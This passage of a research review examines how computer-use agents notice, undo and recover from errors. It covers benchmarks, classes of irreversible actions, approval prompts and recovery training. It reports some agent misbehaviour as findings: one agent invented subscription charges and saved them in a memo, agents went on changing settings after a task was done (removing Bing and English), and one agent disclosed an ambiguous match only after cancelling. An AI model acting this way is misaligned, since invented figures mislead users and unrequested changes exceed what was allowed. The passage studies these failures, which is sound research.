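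Human judgments suggest that both checks are useful. When the replay and the screen comparison disagreed, people agreed with the combined verdict 81.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the screen comparison alone and 38.8% for the replay alone. The evidence that the test beats an AI judge is much weaker. When its verdicts differed from GPT-5.4's, people sided with the test only 54% of the time.

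### Agents rarely go back unless told to

Bang and colleagues tested the computer-use version of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three open models (Qwen3.5-9B, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B) on OSWorld. They also tested all but UI-TARS on WindowsAgentArena.

Given only the original task instruction, the agents rarely returned to the target state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the open models at ordinary tasks, did so less than 1% of the time on average. The researchers then told the agents explicitly to go back and showed them a screenshot of the target. Some versions of this instruction also included the history of the run or Claude's summary of it. Explicit instruction raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks.

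The general-purpose models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) gained most. EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which had extensive further training on computer tasks, gained less. Bang and colleagues suggest that this training weakened their ability to go back because it used only runs that move forward. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. EvoCUA's recovery rate also varied widely by benchmark. With explicit instructions, it recovered in 0% to 4% of short tests on OSWorld and 14% to 20% on WindowsAgentArena, depending on the model settings.

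The results without explicit instruction probably understate how well agents cope with errors. An agent that closes a dialog it opened by mistake and carries on with its task has dealt with the error, but it will have moved past the target state by the time the harness checks. This would explain why allowing more steps lowered the scores. Claude's unprompted recovery rate was 27.0% with a limit of two steps and 6.4% with a limit of ten, and GPT-5.4's fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. The test shows only that agents seldom return to an earlier state and stay there, which doesn't mean they can't repair errors.

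### What recovery adds to whole tasks

To estimate the value of perfect recovery, Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA had failed. An AI model identified the step where each run went wrong. The harness reset the machine and replayed the run up to one of three points: the step just before the error, a random earlier step, or a step the AI model recommended. EvoCUA made five new attempts from each point and five from the beginning.

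With the same number of retries, all three starting points beat a full restart, even the random earlier step, so a harness may not need to find the ideal place to resume. The advantage was largest with one or two retries and shrank as the number grew. But pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the benefit in practice depends on someone recognizing the successful attempt.

The gains were much smaller when the agents had to find their own way back. In this experiment, an AI model checked every step for errors. When it found one, it chose an earlier step to return to, and the agent had up to ten actions to get there. The table gives OSWorld success rates, with the variation between runs after the ± sign. The second column shows what the agent received along with the target screenshot.

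| Model | Recovery information | Runs | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the target | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 44.3% ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 41.1% ± 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the error | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.5% ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No history | 3 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.2% ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 2 | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
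| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 2 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Summary | 2 | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Summary | 2 | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |

Only the first row shows a change clearly larger than the variation between runs. That row reports the best of four methods, each tested three times, so its 4.9-point gain is probably an overestimate. Claude's gain and the losses of UI-TARS and EvoCUA are about as large as the variation or smaller, and two runs are too few to tell whether these changes are real.

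Bang and colleagues conclude that weak recovery can make an agent worse. The table alone doesn't establish this, but there is some other evidence. Allowing more recovery attempts per task helped Qwen and UI-TARS but hurt EvoCUA, which was the worst at returning to an earlier state.

The recorded runs also show how a failed recovery can mislead an agent. After each recovery attempt, the harness cut the agent's history back to the target step and added a note that it had restored the environment. If the attempt had failed, both the history and the note were wrong.

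In one run, the agent had to right-align the text in a text box. After the failed recovery, the pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. The agent inferred from its history that the font list was open, so it scrolled down to find the font, although a terminal window now covered the program. A harness could reduce this risk by comparing the screen with the saved target before reporting to the agent that recovery has worked.

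### Searching with backtracking

*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, January 2026) builds recovery into how an agent explores. It represents a task as a tree in which each point is a state of the software and each branch is an action. The agent searches this tree depth-first, following one branch as far as it goes and, if that fails, returning to the nearest earlier state with an untried action.

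Three components share the work. GPT-4o serves as both the planner and the tracker, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the executor, which operates the screen. With the dissolve transition, a run might go like this:

1. The planner writes a list of subtasks: select the first slide, find the transitions in the Slide menu, choose "dissolve", and save the file.
2. The executor selects the slide and opens the Slide menu.
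3. After each action, the tracker updates the list and decides whether to continue, backtrack, give up or declare the task finished. When the menu turns out to contain no list of transitions, it chooses to backtrack.
4. The executor uses the history to work out how to get back, and closes the menu.
5. The tracker checks whether the agent is back in a valid state. If not, the executor tries again.
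6. The system records the Slide menu as a failed path, and the planner writes a new plan that avoids it, perhaps using the sidebar.

In the formal version of the search, the agent backtracks once it has tried every action available in a state. A real screen has too many possible actions to try them all, so the method depends on the tracker detecting dead ends.

An earlier system, BackTrackAgent, checked each action and could go back only one step. Lu and colleagues found that an error usually becomes apparent only several steps later, so their agent can go back further. Returning took 2.72 steps on average.

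| Version | OSWorld success |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 24.0% |
| Full BEAP-Agent | 28.2% |
| Without backtracking | 26.3% |
| Without the tracker | 23.6% |

Lu and colleagues report a 17.5% relative improvement over UI-TARS alone. This is 4.2 percentage points, or about 15 of the 369 tasks, and some of it may come from adding GPT-4o. Backtracking accounts for 1.9 points, or about seven tasks. That gain could be chance, because Lu and colleagues don't report variation between runs, and in Bang and colleagues' tests, UI-TARS varied by about 1.6 points between runs of the same system. The 4.6-point drop when the tracker is removed is stronger evidence that recovery helps, but the tracker also updates the plan, so this doesn't isolate the effect of recovery.

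The agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks (about 132), and 65.5% of its attempts to return succeeded. If the seven extra tasks are a real gain, backtracking changed the outcome in only about one in twenty of the tasks where the agent used it. After returning to a valid state, the agent still has the same limited knowledge of where to go next. The tracker also relies on the screen to detect whether the agent has recovered, so it could miss a changed settings file.

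Later systems score far higher on OSWorld without this kind of search. Wang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. BEAP-Agent is mainly useful as a clear design for backtracking, and its scores are weak evidence of how much the method would help a current model.

### Recovery in newer models

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of recovery in recent models. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six models on MyPCBench, a set of 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer. In each run, people marked the first error that the agent never undid. The harness then recreated the computer's state at that point and every five steps after it, up to 25 steps later or until the run ended. From each state, the same model had up to 100 more steps to continue the task. It received the original instruction and its own history, but only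 the 20 most recent screenshots.

Each model made three separate attempts at each faulty state. It received no help in the first, a warning that an error existed in the second, and the error's location and type in the third.

| Model | Faulty states | Noticed the error unaided | Recovered unaided | Recovered with a warning | Recovered when told where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
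| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

Recovery here means completing the whole task, so an agent could succeed by repairing the error without returning to an earlier state. The other two models, both open, recovered less than 1% of the time.

Even the strongest models missed most of their errors, and a warning that something was wrong helped only a little. Telling the models where to look helped much more, but they still failed in most cases. Slips such as misclicks were the easiest to fix without help, because they usually show on the next screen. A bad plan can produce a series of normal screens, and no model recovered from a planning error without help when it took over immediately after the mistake.

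Many errors had also spread to other applications. One agent auditing subscriptions skipped the real payment records and invented the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and a draft post. Editing the post would make the current screen look right, but the memo would still be wrong and the agent still wouldn't have the real figures.

When the error lay in another application, no agent recovered without going back to that application. Unaided agents went back only 33% of the time. When told where the error was, they went back 93% of the time but recovered in only 9% of runs.

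Hu and colleagues emphasize that unaided recovery fell to zero 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of the mistake was no longer among the 20 the agent could see. But this drop rests on few recoveries. Across all six models, agents recovered from 5 of 247 states at 20 steps and from none of 180 at 25. If the true rate were the same at both points, chance would produce such a split about one time in sixteen. Losing the screenshot probably does hurt recovery, but this result doesn't prove a sudden collapse.

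The recovery rates also can't replace the "nine errors in ten" in the opening calculation, because the sample excludes any error the agent fixed during its original run. GPT-5.5 completes 85.0% of MyPCBench tasks, so its failures come from the tasks it finds hardest.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tested eleven models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks (63.9%) but got back on track after only 56% to 58% of its wrong turns, the lowest share of any model. The much weaker GUI-Owl-1.5-8B recovered from 82% to 83%. But Sol left the correct path in only 12% to 19% of its steps, about half as often as GUI-Owl, and the wrong turns it does take may be harder to reverse.

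No published test of how agents recover from errors in a graphical interface seems to cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *SecondChance* (2026) includes a fairly recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but its agents call software tools directly instead of using a graphical interface.

### Actions that can't be undone

An agent cannot always return to the earlier state after a mistake. According to Waghmare and Sufi, it can restore that state exactly only if someone has a complete record of it, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for the agent to follow in each.

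| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a spreadsheet | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a document to a customer | Never act without approval |

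Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later. Their rule is safer for an agent working alone because, although a correction can limit the damage, the recipient may already have read the message or acted on it.

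Classifying actions is difficult even for people. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched, and most of the others were stricter. The right class can also depend on details that an agent can't easily see. Closing a browser tab, for example, can destroy an unfinished message. In the pair's tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It didn't restore unsaved text from a formatted editor in any of the three browsers.

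*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo outside effects either, because it restores only the states saved in the checkpoint. If the agent emails a customer and the harness then restores the machine to a point before the email, the customer still has the email, but the agent may have no record of sending it and may send it again. *UndoBench* (2026) includes two defenses against such duplicates: giving each request an identifier that the receiving service can recognize, and checking whether the first attempt went through before trying again.

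### Asking before acting

The other option is to pause before the irreversible step. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The system always asks the user before uploading a file, which is irreversible, but lets the agent scroll without asking. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so an AI model decides whether to ask. Most of a GUI agent's actions are button clicks, so the protection depends heavily on that model's judgment.

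There is little evidence on whether agents ask users questions unprompted. Six tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to question a simulated user, usually because information is missing or contradictory. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% partial credit on these tasks and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. In one task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa-related form instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. These tasks test whether an agent recognizes that it needs information, which is only part of knowing when to stop before an irreversible action.

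*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closer. In some of its tests, an agent has to cancel something, but more than one record fits the request. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other record in 63% of the runs in which it went ahead, but only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

Users would tire of being asked about everything. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out tasks by calling tools. The rules would have produced 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Asking only about the most serious actions would have cut the requests to 1,087. Users who face constant requests may start approving them without reading them. An agent can ask less often by doing the reversible work first, such as writing an email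 and attaching the files, and asking once just before it clicks "Send".

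## Training agents to notice and repair errors

Current agents repair few of their own mistakes, and their training may be part of the reason. Developers usually start with imitation, training the model to produce the action that followed each screen in a recorded run. If they keep only successful runs, nearly every screen in the training data lies on a correct path. For example, an agent trained this way to add slide transitions gets many examples with the correct sidebar open, but none with the wrong menu it might open by mistake.

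*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 result on how mistakes can compound. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on familiar screens. If each mistake leaves it on a familiar screen, it will make an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 steps and one in 100. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too, so on average it gets about 11 of 50 steps wrong, or 37 of 100. Doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong steps. Real agents do better because they sometimes recover from mistakes, and recovery training is meant to make that happen more often.

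### Corrections to copy, or outcomes to learn from

One method is to train agents to imitate corrected runs. Each training example pairs a screen that follows a mistake with a good next action, so somebody has to find where the run went wrong and supply the correction. The mistake stays in the example as history, but the agent learns to imitate only the correction.

The other method is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. This requires a reliable check of the result, a machine the harness can reset, and a great many attempts, but no written corrections.

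GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt against the others in its group. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successes a score of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives the same score, so training discourages even a clever recovery if the attempt fails later for another reason.

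With GRPO, the agent also learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, about 34% of groups contain both outcomes. At 1%, only about 8% do. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on recoveries that the agent already manages occasionally, while imitation can teach it recoveries it would never have found.

### Taking over after a mistake

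*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba Cloud, presents a test of error recovery and a way to train it. The test, GUI-RobustEval, uses real mistakes from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure, sorted the causes into 11 types, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step.

In each of the 1,216 test cases, the harness replays a run through the wrong action and then zero, one, three or five further steps. A new agent then takes over. It is given that history as if it were its own and has to finish the task within 50 steps, including the replayed ones.

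The researchers score awareness of an error separately from repair, which they define as completing the task. To score awareness, an AI judge reads the agent's first thought after the takeover and decides whether it recognizes the earlier error. The judge agreed with people at least 96% of the time on a sample of 200.

| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed, 1 step after | Completed, 3 steps after | Completed, 5 steps after |
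|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 33.9% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The table leaves out the "zero steps" results because the paper describes them inconsistently, once as starting right after the wrong action and once as starting from an entirely correct run.

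GPT-5.1 noticed about the same share of errors with and without Jedi, a grounding model that locates items on the screen, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi. An agent can know what went wrong and still be unable to carry out the fix. Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, which seems too strong. With Jedi, GPT-5.1 completed 44.2% of tasks one step after the error, although it noticed only 34.6% of errors overall, so it probably repaired some that its first thought didn't mention.

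In one test case, the task was to stop a particular website from opening when the browser starts. In the replayed run, the agent set the browser to open a new tab instead, which completed the task, but then kept changing settings. When OpenCUA took over, it also kept changing settings and removed Bing from the list of search engines. The agent trained by Bu and colleagues went back to the startup page and confirmed that the website was gone.

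Failing to stop was the hardest type of error to recover from. Five existing agents completed an average of 11.1% of such cases, compared with 45.4% after typing errors.

### How RoTS finds errors and writes corrections

The training method, RoTS (robustness-driven trajectory synthesis), produces mistakes and corrections automatically. One of its tasks involved a computer's language settings:

1. Three existing agents each attempt every one of 20,000 tasks four times, and an AI judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The harness combines each agent's attempts at a task into a tree, in which runs share a branch until their actions differ.
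2. On the successful branches, the harness looks for fragile points, where the agent could easily have gone wrong. The agent proposes several next actions for a screen, and another model estimates how many are correct.
3. The harness replays the run up to a fragile point and lets the agent continue. In the example, the agent had finished the task but now went on to remove English from the list of languages.
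4. On the failed branches, a model compares the run with its neighbors, marks the likely error and writes advice. Here it advised restoring English, because nobody had asked the agent to remove it.
5. The harness replays the run up to the error, and a model continues with the advice in hand. It put English back and completed the task.
6. After 32 rounds of steps 2 to 5, other models discard the incorrect steps from all the runs, successful or not, and separate corrections from ordinary steps.

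The fragility score in step 2 adds a bonus for points that the search has rarely tried:

share of wrong actions + 0.25 × √(ln(visits to the previous point + 1) ÷ (visits to this point + 1))

Suppose the search has continued seven times from one screen, which leads to two others. On the first, half of the proposed actions are wrong and the search has never continued from it, so it scores 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86. On the second, 60% are wrong but the search has continued from it three times, so it scores 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78. The search picks the first screen, which keeps it from repeatedly returning to the same error-prone one.

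The final training set has 800,000 steps, including 80,000 corrections. In one, the agent had to set a picture's hue to 5.5 but typed the number without clearing the box, which then held "55155.9". The training example includes that mistake as history, and the agent learns to recognize the wrong value and select everything in the box before retyping. The example leaves out the written advice, so the trained agent has to work out the correction itself.

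The researchers turned off updates and notifications to make replays reliable. RoTS therefore teaches agents to repair their own mistakes but gives them little practice with interruptions.

### What the corrections added

Bu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on these steps. The larger, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks and solved 33.8% in all four of four runs, a measure called all-pass@4. OpenCUA-32B scored 34.1% and 15.5% on the same measures. RoTS-32B also beat Qwen3-VL-Plus, the strongest of the agents that supplied its training runs, which scored 35.2% and 24.5%. Today's best models score much higher, at over 80% on OSWorld-Verified.

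These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the agents' other training also differs. A smaller experiment isolates it much better. Each row below shows the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 steps. Where the training data includes corrections, they make up a tenth of it.

| Training data | Completed after an error | OSWorld success | OSWorld all-pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
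| Human recordings, no corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human recordings and human corrections | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Human recordings and RoTS corrections | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| RoTS runs, no corrections | 12.1% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| RoTS runs and RoTS corrections | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

As the last two rows show, adding the corrections nearly doubled success after an error and raised average success by 2.9 points, or about 11 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. All-pass@4 rose by 5.5 points, or about 20 tasks, so the corrections seem to have helped consistency more than average success. The researchers don't report how much the scores vary when they repeat the training, so the 2.9-point gain is less certain than the larger ones.

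Corrections of people's mistakes helped very little. The researchers think this is because people mostly make slips that show at once, whereas an agent's bad plan may not show for several steps. But AI models also wrote the RoTS corrections and their reasoning, so a more useful style of explanation could account for part of the difference.

Corrections that reached the end of the task within five steps of the error provided most of the benefit. With only those, the model completed 20.7% of tasks after an error, compared with 22.1% when the researchers included longer ones. When corrections made up 30% of the training data, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. Even RoTS agents trained on the 10% mix sometimes correct things that aren't wrong. On a shopping site, one mistook a half-loaded page for the wrong page and went back twice.

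### AnTrap: failures that training removes and failures that persist

RoTS relies on imitation. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tried reinforcement learning, and their test, AnTrap, covers outside disturbances as well as the agent's own mistakes. It has 236 Android tasks and ten traps in four layers, which follow the agent's loop:

- State traps change what is on the screen, with a pop-up or a blurred area.
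- Thinking traps briefly show the model a false screen, such as one from three steps earlier or one where "Save" reads "Delete".
- Action traps alter the agent's command on its way to the phone, for example by moving a click 20 to 50 pixels away or turning a tap into a long press.
- Round traps disrupt the run as a whole. The phone ignores every command for several steps, jumps to the home screen, or goes back a page.

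Each run contains one trap, at a random point in the first 80% of the allowed steps. All 16 models had lower average pass@3 scores with traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 74.2% to 66.5%, GPT-5.4 from 65.3% to 56.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 29.7% to 21.8%. Human scores fell only from 94.1% to 93.4%, so the tasks remained possible.

The researchers then trained two of the models with GRPO on 600 other tasks. The table shows the results for GUI-Owl-7B, and those for UI-TARS follow the same pattern. For the fourth column, they trained ten agents, each on a different trap, and tested each on the trap it was trained on.

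| Trap | Untrained | Trained without traps | Trained on this trap | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average) | 69.1% |
| Pop-up or other interruption | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Part of the screen hidden | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% | 59.7% |
| Outdated screen | 40.7% | 41.9% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| False labels | 58.9% | 59.7% | 64.0% | 60.2% |
| Click lands off target | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% | 62.3% |
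| Wrong type of action | 55.5% | 58.5% | 64.0% | 58.1% |
| Action on another control | 57.2% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| Phone stops responding | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Jump to home screen or recent apps | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Repeatedly sent back | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Training on a particular trap helped most with pop-ups, hidden areas, wrong types of action and off-target clicks, and least with the round traps. The trained agents also improved on tasks without traps, by 6.4 points on average. The gap in success rate between tasks with and without traps narrowed for the four traps where training helped most, but widened for the other six. Averaged over all ten, the relative drop in success caused by traps barely changed, from 24% to 23%, so much of the apparent gain in robustness is general improvement.

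Gan and colleagues conclude that the round traps expose "intrinsic limitations" that training with traps can't fix. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one training method and two older models. When the phone stopped responding, GUI-Owl-7B lost 20.7 points, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, a newer model of about the same size, lost only 3.0. When the models were repeatedly sent back, GUI-Owl-7B lost 27.5 points and the newer model lost 0.8. Something in the newer model's development apparently dealt with most of the problem.

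Among the round traps, a jump to the home screen is caused by a single key press and should be easy to undo by reopening the app. An unresponsive phone can take up to a quarter of the original step limit, but the test allows only 15% more steps, so some failures on this trap may come from running out of steps.

Training on all ten traps together was little better than training on none. Each trap appeared in only about a tenth of the disturbed runs, so a larger training set might have helped. This is a problem for building one robust agent, and ten specialists could not replace it because nobody can know in advance which one a run will need.

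### Whether the gains carry over

The agents in AnTrap practiced on the same kinds of trap they later faced. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on new ones. They wrote 153 desktop interruptions, such as notifications, dialogs and another window taking over the keyboard, and held out 24 for testing. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B in two ways, one using reinforcement learning and the other using ENVS, which first searches for successful runs and then imitates them. They report pass@8 on 300 OSWorld tasks.

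| Training | Clean test | Test with new interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, interrupted | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, interrupted | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Adding interruptions to reinforcement learning made the agent worse, even on the test with interruptions. With ENVS, adding them raised the score on that test by 0.7 points, or two tasks. Nearly all of the rise from 20.3% to 29.0% came from learning to do the tasks rather than from greater robustness to interruptions the agent had never met, as the comparison with agents trained without interruptions shows.

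That learning was also mostly confined to the tasks in the training set. On the 86 tasks that ENVS practiced with interruptions, success on the interrupted test rose from 66.3% to 88.4%. On the 214 others, it rose from 1.9% to 5.1%, or from four tasks to eleven. The interruptions were fairly mild, lowering the untrained agent's success rate by only 2.4 points. This left little robustness to gain, and a harsher test might show a larger improvement.

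Evidence on how well agents handle new applications is mixed, and it covers ordinary task success rather than recovery from errors. UI-Voyager-4B, a model trained specifically to control interfaces, lost 25.3 points when Tran and colleagues moved familiar tasks to unfamiliar Android apps. In *UI-Mem*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report strong generalization to unseen applications. During reinforcement learning, they gave the agent more hints from past experience on some attempts at a task than on others, so that it would learn to manage without hints.

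A company that knows which software its agent will use can also train the agent further on that software. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites an experiment, AndroidWorld-Generalization, in which further training on a new app improved performance on that app. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that earlier training carried over, because the agent had also trained on the new app.

Training on varied interfaces has also had mixed results. In *GUI-Perturbed*, training on altered styles and zoom levels didn't help. Park and colleagues found that training on different users' content did help with new users, possibly because they rewarded progress specifically on the screens that differ between users.

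### Can ordinary training make recovery worse?

Bang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on runs that only move forward may weaken recovery. The RoTS agents recovered better after a great deal of further training, but a tenth of that training consisted of corrections, so the result doesn't contradict the suggestion. The two studies also measure different things. Bang and colleagues test whether the agent returned to an earlier state, while Bu and colleagues test whether it finished the task, which it can often do without going back.

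Forward-only training doesn't seem to reduce the chance of finishing a task after an error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed about 3% of the tasks in GUI-RobustEval before training and 12.1% after training on RoTS runs without corrections, presumably because it had improved overall. In AnTrap, training without traps raised GUI-Owl-7B's clean success rate by 6.8 points, but its average success rate with traps by only 1.2 points.

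In one test by Zhou and colleagues, UI-TARS became worse at declining instructions to click something that isn't on the screen after ENVS training on clean runs. It declined in 14.8% of cases before training, 1.9% after training on clean runs and 16.7% after training on interrupted ones. The percentages match 8, 1 and 9 cases out of 54, so the test was small, but a fall from eight to one is unlikely to be chance. An agent trained only on clean runs may have learned that the target is always there.

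Bang and colleagues propose training on corrections as future work. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one with corrections and one without, and then measure whether each can return to an earlier state and whether it finishes the task. Bang and colleagues' test could be used for the first measurement.
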